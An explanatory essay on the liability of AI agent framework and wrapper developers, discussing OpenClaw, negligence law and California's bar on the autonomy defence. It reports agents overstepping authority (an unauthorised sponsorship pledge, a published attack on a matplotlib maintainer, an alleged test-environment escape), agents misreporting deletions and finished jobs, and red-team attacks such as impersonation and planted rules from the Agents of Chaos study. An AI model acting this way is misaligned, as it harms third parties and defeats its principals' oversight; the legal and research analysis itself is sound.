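# The responsibility of AI agent framework and wrapper developers for harm their software enables

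## Who builds an agent, and what the scaffold adds

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to act on other systems, for example by editing files, running commands, sending messages or buying things. The model itself only takes in text and returns text. Other software, called the scaffold, turns some of that text into actions. The people who write scaffolds have often had no part in training the model. One programmer can write a working scaffold in a weekend, using a model that a large company trained and charges for by the call. If the resulting agent promises to pay out someone's money or publishes false claims about a stranger, a court may have to decide whether the programmer is liable, along with the company behind the model and the person who set the agent running.

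Different texts use different names for these parties. A *model provider* trains the model and supplies it, either through an API (a connection over which one program sends requests to another) or as downloadable weights, the numbers that make up the model. A *scaffold developer* writes software around a model that someone else trained. Some scaffold developers publish a *framework*, a scaffold for others to build on. Others sell a *wrapper*, a product that offers another company's model through its own interface and instructions. The *deployer* is the person or organisation that puts a particular agent into use. *Downstream harm* is loss or injury that an agent causes after the developer has released the scaffold, and the people who suffer it may never have used the software.

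### One request, step by step

Anthropic, which trains the Claude models, also publishes a kit for building agents on them. Its *How the agent loop works* traces, from start to finish, how an agent handles a programmer's request to fix the failing tests in a code file.

1. The scaffold packs up everything the model will receive: the programmer's request, the conversation so far, the standing instructions that a developer wrote in advance (the system prompt) and a description of each available tool.
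2. The scaffold sends this package to the model, which returns text. The text may be an answer, or it may be a request, in a set format, to run a named tool with certain inputs. Here it is a request to run the tests. Nothing has yet happened on the programmer's computer.
3. The scaffold checks the request against its permission rules. Depending on those rules it goes ahead, refuses, or stops and asks a person.
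4. If the request passes, the scaffold runs the tool and collects the result, in this case three failed tests.
5. The scaffold adds the result to the package and calls the model again. The second reply asks to read two files. The third asks to change the code and rerun the tests, which now pass. The fourth contains only text, with no tool request, and the loop ends there.

The model has no access to the user's history or to any tool unless the scaffold includes them in the package at the first step. The freeCodeCamp tutorial *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* calls this assembly the most consequential engineering decision in any agent. At the third step, the scaffold's permission check determines what reaches the outside world. Anthropic tells builders that Claude determines which tools to call, "but you control whether those calls are allowed to execute". If a call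 is refused, the scaffold passes the refusal back to the model as a result, and the model typically tries another route or reports that it could not continue. A large job can run to dozens of tool calls, and Anthropic's kit sets no limit on turns or spending unless the builder adds one.

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, shows how this loop can remove human decisions from the chain of events behind an injury. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft an email reads the draft and decides whether to send it, but an agent asked to book the cheapest flight may search, compare, enter card details and buy with no further human step. Yao retells a *New York Times* account of Sebastian Heyneman, who in early 2026 asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a sponsorship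 of 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He could not pay it, and ended up spending nearly 4,000 euros to attend. The agent seems to have made its promise in correspondence, so a permission check in the scaffold would have caught it only if the check covered messages, not just payments.

### Who decides what

Two agents built on the same model can differ enormously in the damage they are able to do because their scaffolds differ. The scaffold's developer chooses which tools to offer, and an agent with no payment tool and no browser cannot pay anyone. The developer also sets the default permissions, decides which actions need a person's confirmation, and writes the standing instructions that ship with the software. The developer decides what the agent remembers between sessions and what it logs, which determines how much anyone can reconstruct after an accident. The developer also chooses whether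 commands run on the user's real machine or in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a mistake does little damage. A deployer can override many of these choices later, but one who never changes the settings runs the agent as its developer shipped it.

Other people hold the remaining controls.

| Party | What that party decides |
|---|---|
| Model provider | How to train the model and which requests it learns to refuse; content filters and abuse monitoring on the provider's own servers; terms of use; whose access to cut off |
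| Deployer | Which agent to run and for what job; which accounts, files and passwords to hand over; changes to the defaults; how closely to watch |
| Plug-in author | The code of an added tool, and any instructions that come with it |
| Code host | Whether to list, flag or remove a framework or a plug-in |

A provider that supplies its model through an API receives the text of every call and can stop serving a customer, but it has no such access to or control over copies of a model whose weights it has released for download. In both cases, the permission check is part of the scaffold. Filters and permission checks are both *guardrails*, meaning any measures that limit what a model or agent will do, but different people install them and can remove them. A malicious plug-in author can also slip hostile code past everyone else listed in the table.

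Some companies hold several of these positions at once. OpenAI trains the model inside its ChatGPT Agent, writes the scaffold and hosts the agent. More often, different companies hold them, and each knows different things. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a supply chain that runs from the model's developer, through one or more businesses that adapt the model, to the user and finally to the "recipient", who experiences the AI's action but had no part in producing it. (The paper calls the adapting business a deployer, but the EU's AI Act assigns these terms differently.) The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not its eventual uses. The adapting businesses are often smaller and less technically capable, yet they fit the model to the setting where harm occurs. Users know their own purposes but may not know about failures that someone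 further up the chain has already identified. The paper concludes that no single actor has the complete picture, and that placing every duty on one of them would make that party liable for things outside its knowledge and control. Microsoft, which holds several positions in this chain, funded the research. The paper's description of who knows what is credible enough without that conclusion, since people who make parts for other people's products usually have only partial knowledge.

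*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of thirty prominent agents, gives the example of HubSpot, a business software company that lets customers build agents by filling in templates. HubSpot supplies the scaffold, OpenAI supplies the model, and the customer chooses the task and the trigger. Actions need a person's approval unless the customer turns that requirement off, though agents that start automatically can run in the background without approval. The *Index* calls the deployed agent a joint product of the platform and its business customer, neither of whom can fully see or control what the other contributed.

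### OpenClaw

The best-known scaffold from outside the large AI companies is OpenClaw. Peter Steinberger, a programmer then working from Austria, wrote it as a weekend project in late 2025 and called it first Clawdbot, then Moltbot. It runs on the user's own machine and takes instructions through chat apps such as Telegram or WhatsApp. Fortune (2026) portrayed him as a solo builder losing up to $10,000 a month on the server. In February 2026 he took a job at OpenAI. *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised OpenClaw would continue in a foundation as an open-source project with OpenAI's continued support.

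That foundation now exists as a US non-profit with paid engineers. It publishes the code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and resell the software. In OpenClaw's announcement of the foundation, Steinberger and a co-signatory write that "Peter keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones". He works for OpenAI, where he also leads a team that works on the product. OpenAI is one of the foundation's major donors, and the University of Michigan is the largest. Red Hat and Tencent lend maintainers, thousands of volunteers have contributed code, and Microsoft and NVIDIA have built their own products on OpenClaw. An injured person who wanted to sue "the developer of OpenClaw" would first have to work out which of these people or organisations to name as the defendant.

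OpenClaw has no model of its own. *Agents Unleashed*, a newsletter, reported in early 2026 that it defaulted to Anthropic's Claude Opus or Llama 3.3 70B, a downloadable model from Meta, with Google's and OpenAI's models among the alternatives. Kaoutar El Maghraoui, a research scientist at IBM, argued in remarks IBM published that this design challenges the common hypothesis that a reliable and safe agent needs one provider to tightly control its model, memory, tools and security. OpenClaw stores its memory in plain text files. One describes the user, another holds the rules for the agent's behaviour, and a third sets when the agent becomes active and connects to other applications. Both the user and the agent can edit these files, so after some weeks the agent's standing instructions may no longer match what any developer shipped.

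OpenClaw's *Agent loop* describes a sequence much like Anthropic's and gives the settings its developers chose. Plug-ins can block a tool call before it runs. By default, one attempt at a task can run for 48 hours, and a backup model that takes over gets another 48. The audit log records which tools ran and how they ended, but not the prompts or the tools' inputs and outputs, which stay in the session transcript.

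The project's developers are unusually frank about what they do not protect. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* supports one trusted operator, or one team whose members trust each other, per installation. Everyone who can message an agent shares its powers, and the developers write that most failures come down to "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked". By default, an agent running outside a sandbox can read the transcripts of every other agent on the same installation, including other users'. Commands also run on the host computer by default without an approval prompt, which the developers call "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". Prompt injection is text in a web page, email or message that steers the model as if it were a legitimate instruction. The developers close reports of it without action unless the attack also gets around a policy, a login or a sandbox.

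By contrast, OpenClaw's *Security* describes the defaults as conservative. The central program accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code instead of following their instructions, and group chats need the operator's permission. Some packaged versions are more exposed, and the developers document those exceptions. The two accounts are compatible because OpenClaw's defaults tightly restrict who may talk to the agent but put few limits on what it may do once it is running. They therefore protect the operator better than they protect other people the agent might harm. Pairing codes would not have prevented an incident that Yao describes. In February 2026, according to Yao, the maintainer of a software project reported that an agent in an OpenClaw-style setup had published a personal attack after the project rejected its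 code. The agent's operator had reportedly given it wide freedom, including a blog, and had not reviewed the post.

OpenClaw's design has since changed. At the end of August, Franzen (2026) reported in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding* that version 2.0 brought stronger sandboxing, role-based permissions, approval controls and auditing, and that public interest had fallen well below its March peak. A month later the project announced a separate edition for sensitive workplaces, still in development. Lin (2026) explained in *OpenClaw Enterprise* that this edition was needed because IT departments in most organisations banned platforms like OpenClaw altogether by default.

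### Few models, little published about safety

OpenClaw's dependence on other companies' models is normal. In the latest edition of the AI Agent Index, which describes the market at the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues found that almost all of their thirty agents rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Ten of the thirty come from those three companies themselves, according to the list on the Index's website. Apart from those three, only Chinese developers run their own models.

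The survey recorded eight items of safety information for each agent, such as test results, sandboxing and known incidents. The annotators found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries. Agents for business workflows had the highest share of empty entries, at 66 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for chat products. The developers of 25 of the thirty agents disclose no internal safety results, and there is no information about outside testing for 23 agents. Nine agents have no documented guardrails. Platforms on which customers build their own agents tend to offer guardrails as optional modules.

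Only four of the surveyed agents had a system card (a formal report of safety tests) that covered the agent and not just the underlying model: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from companies that train their own models, so none of the surveyed developers who build on somebody else's model had published such a report. A buyer who reads the model provider's report learns little about the tools, memory and permission rules, which are the scaffold developer's own work.

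These figures measure only what companies have published. A company with an empty entry may have a careful testing programme that it hasn't written up, and only four of the companies sent substantive comments when Staufer and colleagues asked for corrections. The Index also covers prominent, ready-to-use products and excludes frameworks that need a programmer to set them up, so it provides no evidence about the small open-source projects where a lone author is most likely to face a claim.

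### Four invented cases

Since real scaffolds mix many features and change from month to month, four simple invented ones are easier to reason about.

Case A is a free, general-purpose framework. Its author posts the code online, where anyone can download it and connect it to any model. The framework asks for confirmation before destructive actions such as deleting files or sending money. A user the author doesn't know removes the confirmation step and sets up an agent that defrauds pensioners.

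Case B is a paid, hosted wrapper. A company sells subscriptions to an office assistant that runs on the company's servers and uses another firm's model through an API. The company keeps logs and can suspend any account. A subscriber's agent sends one client's confidential file to another client.

In Case C the framework is free, like the one in Case A, but it ships with confirmation of destructive actions switched off. A small business installs it and keeps the default settings. The agent misreads an instruction and wipes a database that holds a third party's records. OpenClaw's default for commands on the host computer resembles the one in Case C, though its other defaults are stricter.

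Case D is a wrapper sold with *guardrail evasion*, a feature designed to defeat a guardrail that someone else put in place. The seller advertises that the product gets around the model provider's refusals and abuse monitoring. A customer uses it to write threats and extort money from strangers.

Five legal terms are enough to start sorting these out. A *contract* is an agreement that courts will enforce, usually only between the people who made it, so the subscriber in Case B has one with the company and the client whose file went astray probably does not. A *tort* is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue for compensation. *Negligence* is the tort of causing harm to someone by failing to take the reasonable care one owed them. *Strict liability* is liability for harm however careful the defendant was. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in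 LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) explains that US law usually applies strict liability to defective products and negligence to harm from services, and that software has features of both. *Secondary liability* is liability for helping or encouraging another person to commit a wrong. Gabison and Xian also use the term for an employer's liability for an employee's wrongs, which most lawyers call vicarious liability. Secondary liability in the narrower sense is the obvious claim against the seller in Case D, but it is much harder to bring against the author in Case A.

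## When is the scaffold developer a cause of the harm?

In Case C, the framework's developer never touched the database that the small business's agent wiped. A developer facing a claim would naturally reply, "I didn't cause that." This could mean that the developer's work made no difference, that the developer did nothing wrong, or that someone else should pay. Any one of these can be true while the others are false.

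### Cause, blame and payment

Someone is a *cause* of a harm if it would not have happened without what they did. Lawyers call this the but-for test, and many people can meet it. The business would not have had the agent without the framework, but it also needed the model, the rented server and its own decision to install the software. Courts therefore add a limit called proximate cause, under which a defendant is liable only for the kinds of harm that its conduct made foreseeable.

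Someone is *to blame* if they acted worse than they should have, given what they knew and could do. A careful driver whose tyre bursts from a hidden flaw causes a crash without being to blame for it. A developer who ships a reckless default that no user triggers has behaved badly but caused no harm. The *right party to pay* may be someone who is not to blame. For example, an employer usually pays for a delivery driver's careless accident even if it chose and trained the driver well, because it profits from the deliveries and can insure against accidents. Negligence law also requires that the defendant owed the injured person a duty of care.

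Developers who deny responsibility usually say that the model chose the harmful action, that the user told it to act that way, or that they only published code. How convincing each denial is depends on how much control the developer had over the agent's actions, whether that kind of harm was foreseeable, and how easily the developer could have prevented it.

### "The model chose to do it"

Written out in full, the argument runs like this:

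1. The harmful step appears nowhere in the developer's code. The model selected it while the agent was running.
2. When someone else freely chooses to do harm, that choice breaks the chain leading back to earlier contributors.
3. The model's selection of a step is a choice of that kind.
4. So the developer is not a legal cause of the harm.

Step 1 is usually true, but step 2 is too strong. A burglar freely chooses to enter a warehouse, yet the security firm that left the door unlocked may still have to compensate the owner for the stolen goods, because the owner hired it to prevent burglary. Step 3 is weaker still. A person's free choice can relieve earlier contributors of liability partly because that person can be held liable instead. A model owns nothing and nobody can sue it, so if its choice relieved the earlier contributors, the victim would have no one to claim from.

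The developer also has control over whether text becomes action, since the scaffold controls whether the model's output is run. In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, Burgess (2026) bases an argument on this using promise theory, a formal account of how independent parties cooperate. Its basic rule is that nobody can make promises on another's behalf. Whoever receives an offer may accept or refuse it, so in a chain of suppliers the party farthest downstream makes the final decision. Burgess therefore holds the model provider responsible for accepting a prompt and answering it, and whoever integrates the agent responsible for accepting the answer and acting on it, since neither is obliged to do so.

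That answers a developer who only blames those upstream, but the power to refuse a reply doesn't show that a reasonable developer would have refused it. The agent's owner is also farther downstream than the developer. Burgess therefore gives the owner "the ultimate responsibility", which is very close to the developer's next defence.

Yao concedes that a developer can't foresee which particular error a model will make, or which route an agent will take to a loosely stated goal. Some scholars answer that courts should consider the general class of failure, which is plainly foreseeable even if each instance is a surprise. Yao accepts that this is a reason developers must take some care, but thinks it doesn't help with the harder problem of dividing fault among several parties. That seems right, because the model provider and the deployer could have foreseen the same class of failure.

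Some kinds of action are easier to prevent than others. A scaffold can require approval for every deletion or payment with little downside beyond some irritation. Stopping the Davos sponsorship would have required holding every outgoing message for approval, which would defeat the purpose of an agent that handles correspondence. In such a case, "the model chose to do it" is still some evidence that no sensible check would have caught the act.

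### "The user told it to"

Here the developer argues that the user who deployed the agent is responsible. The user set the goal, the agent pursued it, and the maker of a neutral tool isn't to blame for what its owner does with it. This argument works when the instruction itself was wrongful. In Case A, the framework is still a but-for cause of the pensioners' losses, but the user chose the fraud, and the developer couldn't stop a stranger from editing a downloaded copy.

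Most instructions are looser than that. In Yao's account, the user typically controls what the agent is to achieve and the agent controls how. Sebastian Heyneman authorised his agent to arrange access to Davos, and the agent chose to do so by committing him to pay for a sponsorship, without asking him. Yao would have courts use the interaction log to find the point at which the agent's steps went beyond what the user had authorised. "The user told it to" is an accurate description only of the steps before that point. For the later steps, a court has to ask why nothing in the scaffold made the agent stop and check.

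Sometimes an agent acts against the user's instructions. In February 2026, Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI tools, reposted a complaint from someone who had told an OpenClaw agent to "confirm before acting" and then watched it rapidly deleting an inbox. The user couldn't stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer. The model receives such an instruction as text and may not follow it. A permission check in the scaffold's code would have held each command until the user approved it, but OpenClaw's defaults let commands run on the host computer without one. The developers controlled those defaults and could easily have required approval. The danger was also foreseeable enough that the user had given an instruction to prevent it.

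### "I only published code"

The developer of a free framework can argue that code does nothing until someone runs it, and that people aren't responsible for what they can't control. After publication, the developer can't monitor or recall copies of the framework. The developer can also argue that someone else would have published a similar framework if they hadn't.

The premise about control doesn't hold for every developer. The company in Case B controls its assistant for as long as it hosts it. Free projects usually keep issuing updates too, as OpenClaw did with version 2.0, though they can't make anyone install them. More importantly, developers lose control only at release. Before that, the author in Case C chose whether confirmation would be on or off by default, could expect many users to keep that setting, and could have reversed it with almost no effort.

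An approval prompt might not have saved the records. If the small business's staff approve every prompt without reading it, the agent would have wiped the database anyway, and the default of running without approval was not a but-for cause of the loss. A developer can be at fault for a bad default and still avoid liability because the default did not cause the harm.

Even if someone else would have published a similar framework, this one ran the command. The availability of alternatives matters more to how much the developer is to blame, because one more ordinary framework adds little to the existing danger, while a harmful feature that nobody else offers adds a good deal.

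### Agents of Chaos

These arguments about control depend on a scaffold's design making a real difference to what an agent does. An experiment on OpenClaw provides detailed evidence. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents on isolated virtual machines, with email accounts, long-term memory and access to a chat server shared with people and other agents. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers tried to break them. The paper presents eleven case studies, one carried out after the two weeks ended, and five more in which the attack failed.

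In the most quoted incident, a researcher who did not own the agent asked it to keep a secret and then to delete the email containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting a single email. When pressed, it proposed what it called the "nuclear option", asked for approval twice, and wiped its own email setup. It reported that the secret was gone, but the owner found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

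Other agents gave private information to people who had no right to it. One gave a stranger records of 124 emails and then the full text of nine. Another refused to reveal a Social Security number when asked directly but forwarded the whole email that contained it, along with bank and medical details. A researcher told two agents to answer each other's messages, and they kept replying for at least nine days. One agent started background programs with no end condition and reported the job done. A researcher filled an email server's storage by sending about ten large attachments.

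Some attacks exploited how the agent judged who was in charge. One researcher, whom an agent had named publicly without consent, kept rejecting its apologies until it agreed to leave the server. Another persuaded an agent to adopt a written "constitution" stored in an outside document that the researcher could still edit. The researcher later added rules that led the agent to remove members from the chat server and try to get other agents to shut down. A third posed as an agent's owner and had it send a false accusation against a named person to its entire mailing list. The eleven cases were not all failures; in one, two agents helped each other work out how to download research papers.

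Shapira and colleagues divide these failures into contingent ones, which better engineering would fix, and fundamental ones, which come from the way language models work. A model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, so it can't reliably tell its owner's order from an order in someone's email. The paper does not separate scaffold failures from model failures, but its descriptions allow a rough division.

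| Incident | What the scaffold or its configuration contributed | What the model contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent wipes its email set-up | No tool for deleting one email; no check before a drastic step | Proposed the reset and reported a deletion that had not happened |
| Agent gives private email to strangers | No enforced difference between the owner and anyone else | Saw the danger in a direct request and missed it in an indirect one |
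| Agent cannot end a hostile conversation | No way to mute a person or stop replying | Offered ever larger concessions |
| Agent obeys planted rules | Memory that could point to a document a stranger controlled | Treated the document's text as orders |
| Programs run without end | No limit on what the agent left running | Created them and moved on |
| Replies on Chinese politics break off | Nothing apparent | The provider's service returned an error |

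Most of the cases in the table can be explained only by using both columns. The strongest sign of the scaffold's influence is an impersonation test in which the model, the agent and the attacker stayed the same. When a researcher posed as the owner in a channel where he had already talked to the agent, the agent noticed that the account was not the owner's and refused. In a new private channel, where the scaffold supplied none of that history, the agent accepted him as the owner, deleted its own memory and configuration files and changed who had administrative access. According to Shapira and colleagues, writing the owner's permanent account number into the standing instructions would partly solve the problem on that chat service.

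Agents with the same design also behaved differently. The two Claude agents each received the same request from a non-owner to move a file, and one refused while the other complied. In the failed attacks, training sometimes protected people when the scaffold did not. One agent shared storage with the email server and could have altered the records directly, but it refused no matter how the researcher argued for it. The study looked for weaknesses and reports no failure rates, so it can't show how much of the damage better scaffolding would prevent. Measuring that would require running the same model with different scaffolds, changing nothing else, and counting the failures.

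Some of the scaffold's faults also came from the lab rather than the developers. The lab chose to give the agents unrestricted command-line access, with administrator rights in some cases, and did not restrict their tools. It also let strangers talk to the agents, although OpenClaw's developers only support use by a single circle of trusted users. The developers could fairly say that the lab used the software outside the conditions they designed it for. An injured outsider might reply that people were bound to connect a chat agent to a chat server.

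### Many hands

Shapira and colleagues list five parties who might be at fault for the wiped email set-up: the non-owner who made the request, the agent that carried it out, the owner who set no access controls, the framework developers, and the model provider. They don't decide among them. They say the framework developers gave the agent unrestricted command-line access, which doesn't fit well with their own account of how the system was set up. If a team that built and watched the whole system can blur these roles, a court examining the incident a year later will have trouble too.

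Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. When enough people contribute to a harm, each can say, often truthfully, that their part was small and that they could not see the rest. Reed and colleagues observed that knowledge, like action, is scattered across the AI supply chain. The scaffold itself can also have many contributors. Willison noted that OpenClaw had 10,000 recorded changes from 600 contributors less than three months after the first change.

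The but-for test can fail when several parties contribute to a harm. Suppose a scaffold with access to private files obeys any stranger who writes to it, and the deployer has also posted the password to those files on a public page. Either lapse alone would have exposed the files, so removing just one would not have prevented the leak, and the test counts neither as a cause. Many US courts deal with this by asking whether each lapse was a substantial factor in the harm.

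Several people can each be fully to blame for the same harm, though I think people often treat blame as a fixed amount to be split among them. If two drivers each run a red light and together crush a pedestrian, one driver's carelessness doesn't reduce the other's. Compensation does have to be divided, because the victim's loss is a single sum. But a scaffold developer who could easily have prevented a foreseeable harm is no less at fault because a model provider could have prevented it too.

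### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent attacked Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Willison recounts that a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun submitted a small performance improvement in response to an issue labelled "Good first issue". Shambaugh closed the submission because the project requires a human to be involved in new code and he had written up the issue to give beginners practice. The agent behind the account, MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking him by name.

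At first nobody knew who ran the agent. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh wrote that either a person had told the agent to retaliate or the attack had arisen from SOUL.md, the editable file that gives an OpenClaw agent its personality. He thought the difference mattered little, since harassment at scale had become possible either way. That may be true of the threat to the public, but the difference matters a great deal for responsibility. If a person ordered the attack, "the user told it to" is true, and the developers supplied a tool for someone else's deliberate wrong. If nobody ordered it, the design of the file and the lack of any check before publication become much more important.

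Shambaugh added in a later post under the same title that the account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and that the attack appeared eight hours in. He read this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. The pattern makes it unlikely that somebody was typing every step, but a single instruction beforehand would produce the same pattern.

In mid-February the operator came forward anonymously, and The Decoder reported his account in *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. He called the project a social experiment and said he had told the agent to find software projects and contribute to them without supervision. He said he sent it short messages such as "Respond how you want", and neither ordered the post nor read it before it was published. He had also rotated between models from several providers so that no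 single company could see everything the agent did. He left the agent running for six days after the post appeared. Shambaugh believed his account of the post. The best evidence would be the session transcripts and the edit history of the personality file, which an OpenClaw agent stores on the operator's own machine.

The operator did publish the personality file. It includes the line "You're important", describes the agent as a god of scientific programming, and instructs it to hold strong opinions, champion free speech and not stand down. It forbids leaking private matters and being an "asshole", but "Everything else is fair game." OpenClaw's default file was milder. Skills421 (2026) reproduced a copy in *An interview with the creator of OpenClaw*, dated 12 February. That copy includes an instruction to be careful with anything public and the line "When in doubt, ask before acting externally."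 The operator's version contains neither.

The developers had shipped a restraint that someone removed, but this is not a complete defense, because the restraint was a sentence in a file that the software invited the agent itself to rewrite. The current default, OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, tells the agent to check before public actions that nobody asked for, but still ends by calling the file "yours to evolve". The project also encourages users to sharpen the personality. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* offers a ready-made prompt that has the agent delete every rule that sounds corporate, and several of its lines are nearly identical to lines in MJ Rathbun's file, including "Charm over cruelty". It is not clear which text came first. The guide does not include the lines in MJ Rathbun's file about the god of programming, free speech and refusing to stand down, and it warns users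 to make the tone suit public settings and to keep operating rules in a different file.

OpenClaw's developers were a but-for cause of the attack, though the case for blaming them is weaker. They could have made the software hold public posts for approval, and they could have foreseen that an opinionated agent with a blog might publish something rude or false. But this operator wanted an agent that published unsupervised and would very probably have switched off the approval step. The stronger complaint is against the operator, who wrote or accepted the agent's instructions, could have read the blog at any time, and let the agent carry on once he knew about the attack. If an operator had merely kept the default settings, the developers would bear more of the blame.

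### California's bar on the autonomy defence

California has removed one of the three denials by statute, at least in its most direct form. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" artificial intelligence that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who sponsored the law as Assembly Bill 316, mainly cited cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025), but its wording also covers agents.

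The section doesn't settle whether they reach someone who wrote only the scaffold. It defines artificial intelligence as an engineered or machine-based system, with some level of autonomy, that can infer from its input how to generate outputs that influence physical or virtual environments. A finished agent fits that definition well, and the company in Case B both built one and runs it. The author in Case A has a better argument for falling outside it, because a framework with no model attached infers nothing. A plaintiff would answer that the harmful system was the whole agent and that the author developed a large part of it. I find the plaintiff's reading more natural, since the model on its own doesn't act on any environment either.

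The section creates no liability, so a plaintiff still has to prove a claim such as negligence. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, Senate amendments of 2 September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence remain available. Under the final text, a defendant may raise any other affirmative defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and may offer evidence of the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". Mondaq's *California eliminates the autonomous AI defense* describes the bar on the autonomy defence as narrow but targeted, and Yao reads it as excluding autonomy only as a standalone defence.

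In Case C, then, the author may not tell a jury that the agent misread the instruction on its own and that this ends the matter. The author may still argue:

- on causation, that the business approved every prompt it ever saw, so a confirmation step would have changed nothing;
- on foreseeability, that nobody could have expected an agent to wipe a database (a poor argument, given that confirmation steps exist to stop exactly this);
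- on comparative fault, that the business kept no backups and gave the agent a password it didn't need.

Comparative fault divides blame by percentage, and the section uses the words "person or entity". Under the ordinary meaning of those words, a jury could assign a share of the blame to the business or the model provider, but not to the model.

The barred argument will be hard to tell from the permitted one. A developer cannot argue that the agent did it by itself, but can argue that no reasonable developer could have foreseen that an agent would do this, and a competent lawyer can easily turn the first argument into the second. A workable test would look at what the evidence concerns. Test results, earlier incidents and warnings from the model provider all bear on what the developer could have known. Evidence that the model's reasoning was complex or independent shows only that the agent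 was autonomous, which is not a defence under the section.

Two 2026 lawsuits in California over the same attack, one brought by the state's attorney general and the other by the nonprofit LASST, raise the issue of foreseeability in a simpler setting. The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in July 2026 hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The attorney general is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance, and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was allegedly testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

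OpenAI trained those models and also ran the agents, so it has no separate model provider or operator to blame, and it knew what its own tests had revealed. A scaffold developer who rents a model through an API has usually seen none of the provider's internal test results. To prove that the harm was foreseeable to that developer, a plaintiff would have to rely on what the provider had disclosed, what the developer had learned from its own tests and user reports, and what was common knowledge about agents in the trade.

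## Negligence and defective products

A stranger harmed by an AI agent usually has no contract with anyone who built it and so has to sue in tort. In the United States, that mostly means suing for negligence, sometimes along with a claim under the rules for defective products. The EU has rewritten its product liability rules to cover software. Under both systems, people with physical injuries have much stronger claims than people who lost money or business records.

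US software developers have seldom had to pay for negligence or defective products. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, a newsletter essay, gives three reasons: most tort law concerns physical harm, lawyers have struggled to define reasonable care in programming, and users accept licences in which developers disclaim all liability. Those disclaimers do not protect developers against claims by people who never accepted the licence.

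### Duty

To win a negligence claim, the stranger must prove that the developer owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused damage of a kind courts compensate.

A company can owe a duty of care to people it has no contract with. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), New York's highest court held Buick liable to a driver who had bought his car from a dealer. The car collapsed because the wood in one wheel was defective. Buick had bought the wheel from another company but could have found the defect by inspecting it. A scaffold developer who builds on another company's model is in a similar position. Nobody can inspect a language model as thoroughly as a wheel, but the developer can test the finished agent and limit the damage a bad reply can do.

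Under the general US rule, people whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm owe reasonable care to those they endanger. They ordinarily have no duty to stop others from doing wrong, unless they have a special relationship with the wrongdoer or the victim. Shipping a default that deletes files without asking is the developer's own conduct. A claim that the author in Case A should have policed strangers' copies is about other people's conduct, and would probably fail for lack of a duty.

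### Breach, with numbers

In 1947 Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge, had to decide whether a barge's owner was careless to leave it unattended in New York harbour, where it broke loose and sank. He reduced the question to a comparison. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. When a precaution only reduces the risk, the right-hand side is the expected loss it prevents.

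Suppose the free framework in Case C, which ships with confirmation of destructive actions switched off, has 500,000 users, and that without confirmation, agents make 3 destructive errors a year for every 10,000 users, or 150 in total. If confirmation cuts the rate to 1 per 10,000, or 50 errors, and the average loss is $3,000, it prevents 100 × $3,000 = $300,000 of loss a year. If confirmation costs $200,000 a year, leaving it out looks careless.

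The result depends heavily on the cost estimate. Changing a default takes a programmer very little time, so nearly all of the $200,000 would be users' time and annoyance. That is 40 cents for each of 500,000 users, or 48 seconds a year at $30 an hour. If the average user instead spends two minutes a year answering prompts, the cost rises to $500,000 and leaving the step out becomes reasonable. A claimant would therefore do better to argue for a prompt before deletions and payments than for one before every command. Users are also more likely to read a prompt that seldom appears.

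Real litigants will rarely have figures like these, so they will argue from known incidents and from what comparable frameworks do. Practice is changing fast, and the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects that running fairly autonomous agents with little oversight, which may look reasonable today, could count as negligent once best practices settle. In federal courts, a claimant generally can't use a safety measure adopted after an injury to prove that the earlier conduct was negligent. Someone hurt by an OpenClaw agent in February 2026 could not use the approval controls in August's version 2.0 to prove negligence, but could use them to show that such a design was feasible if the developers disputed it.

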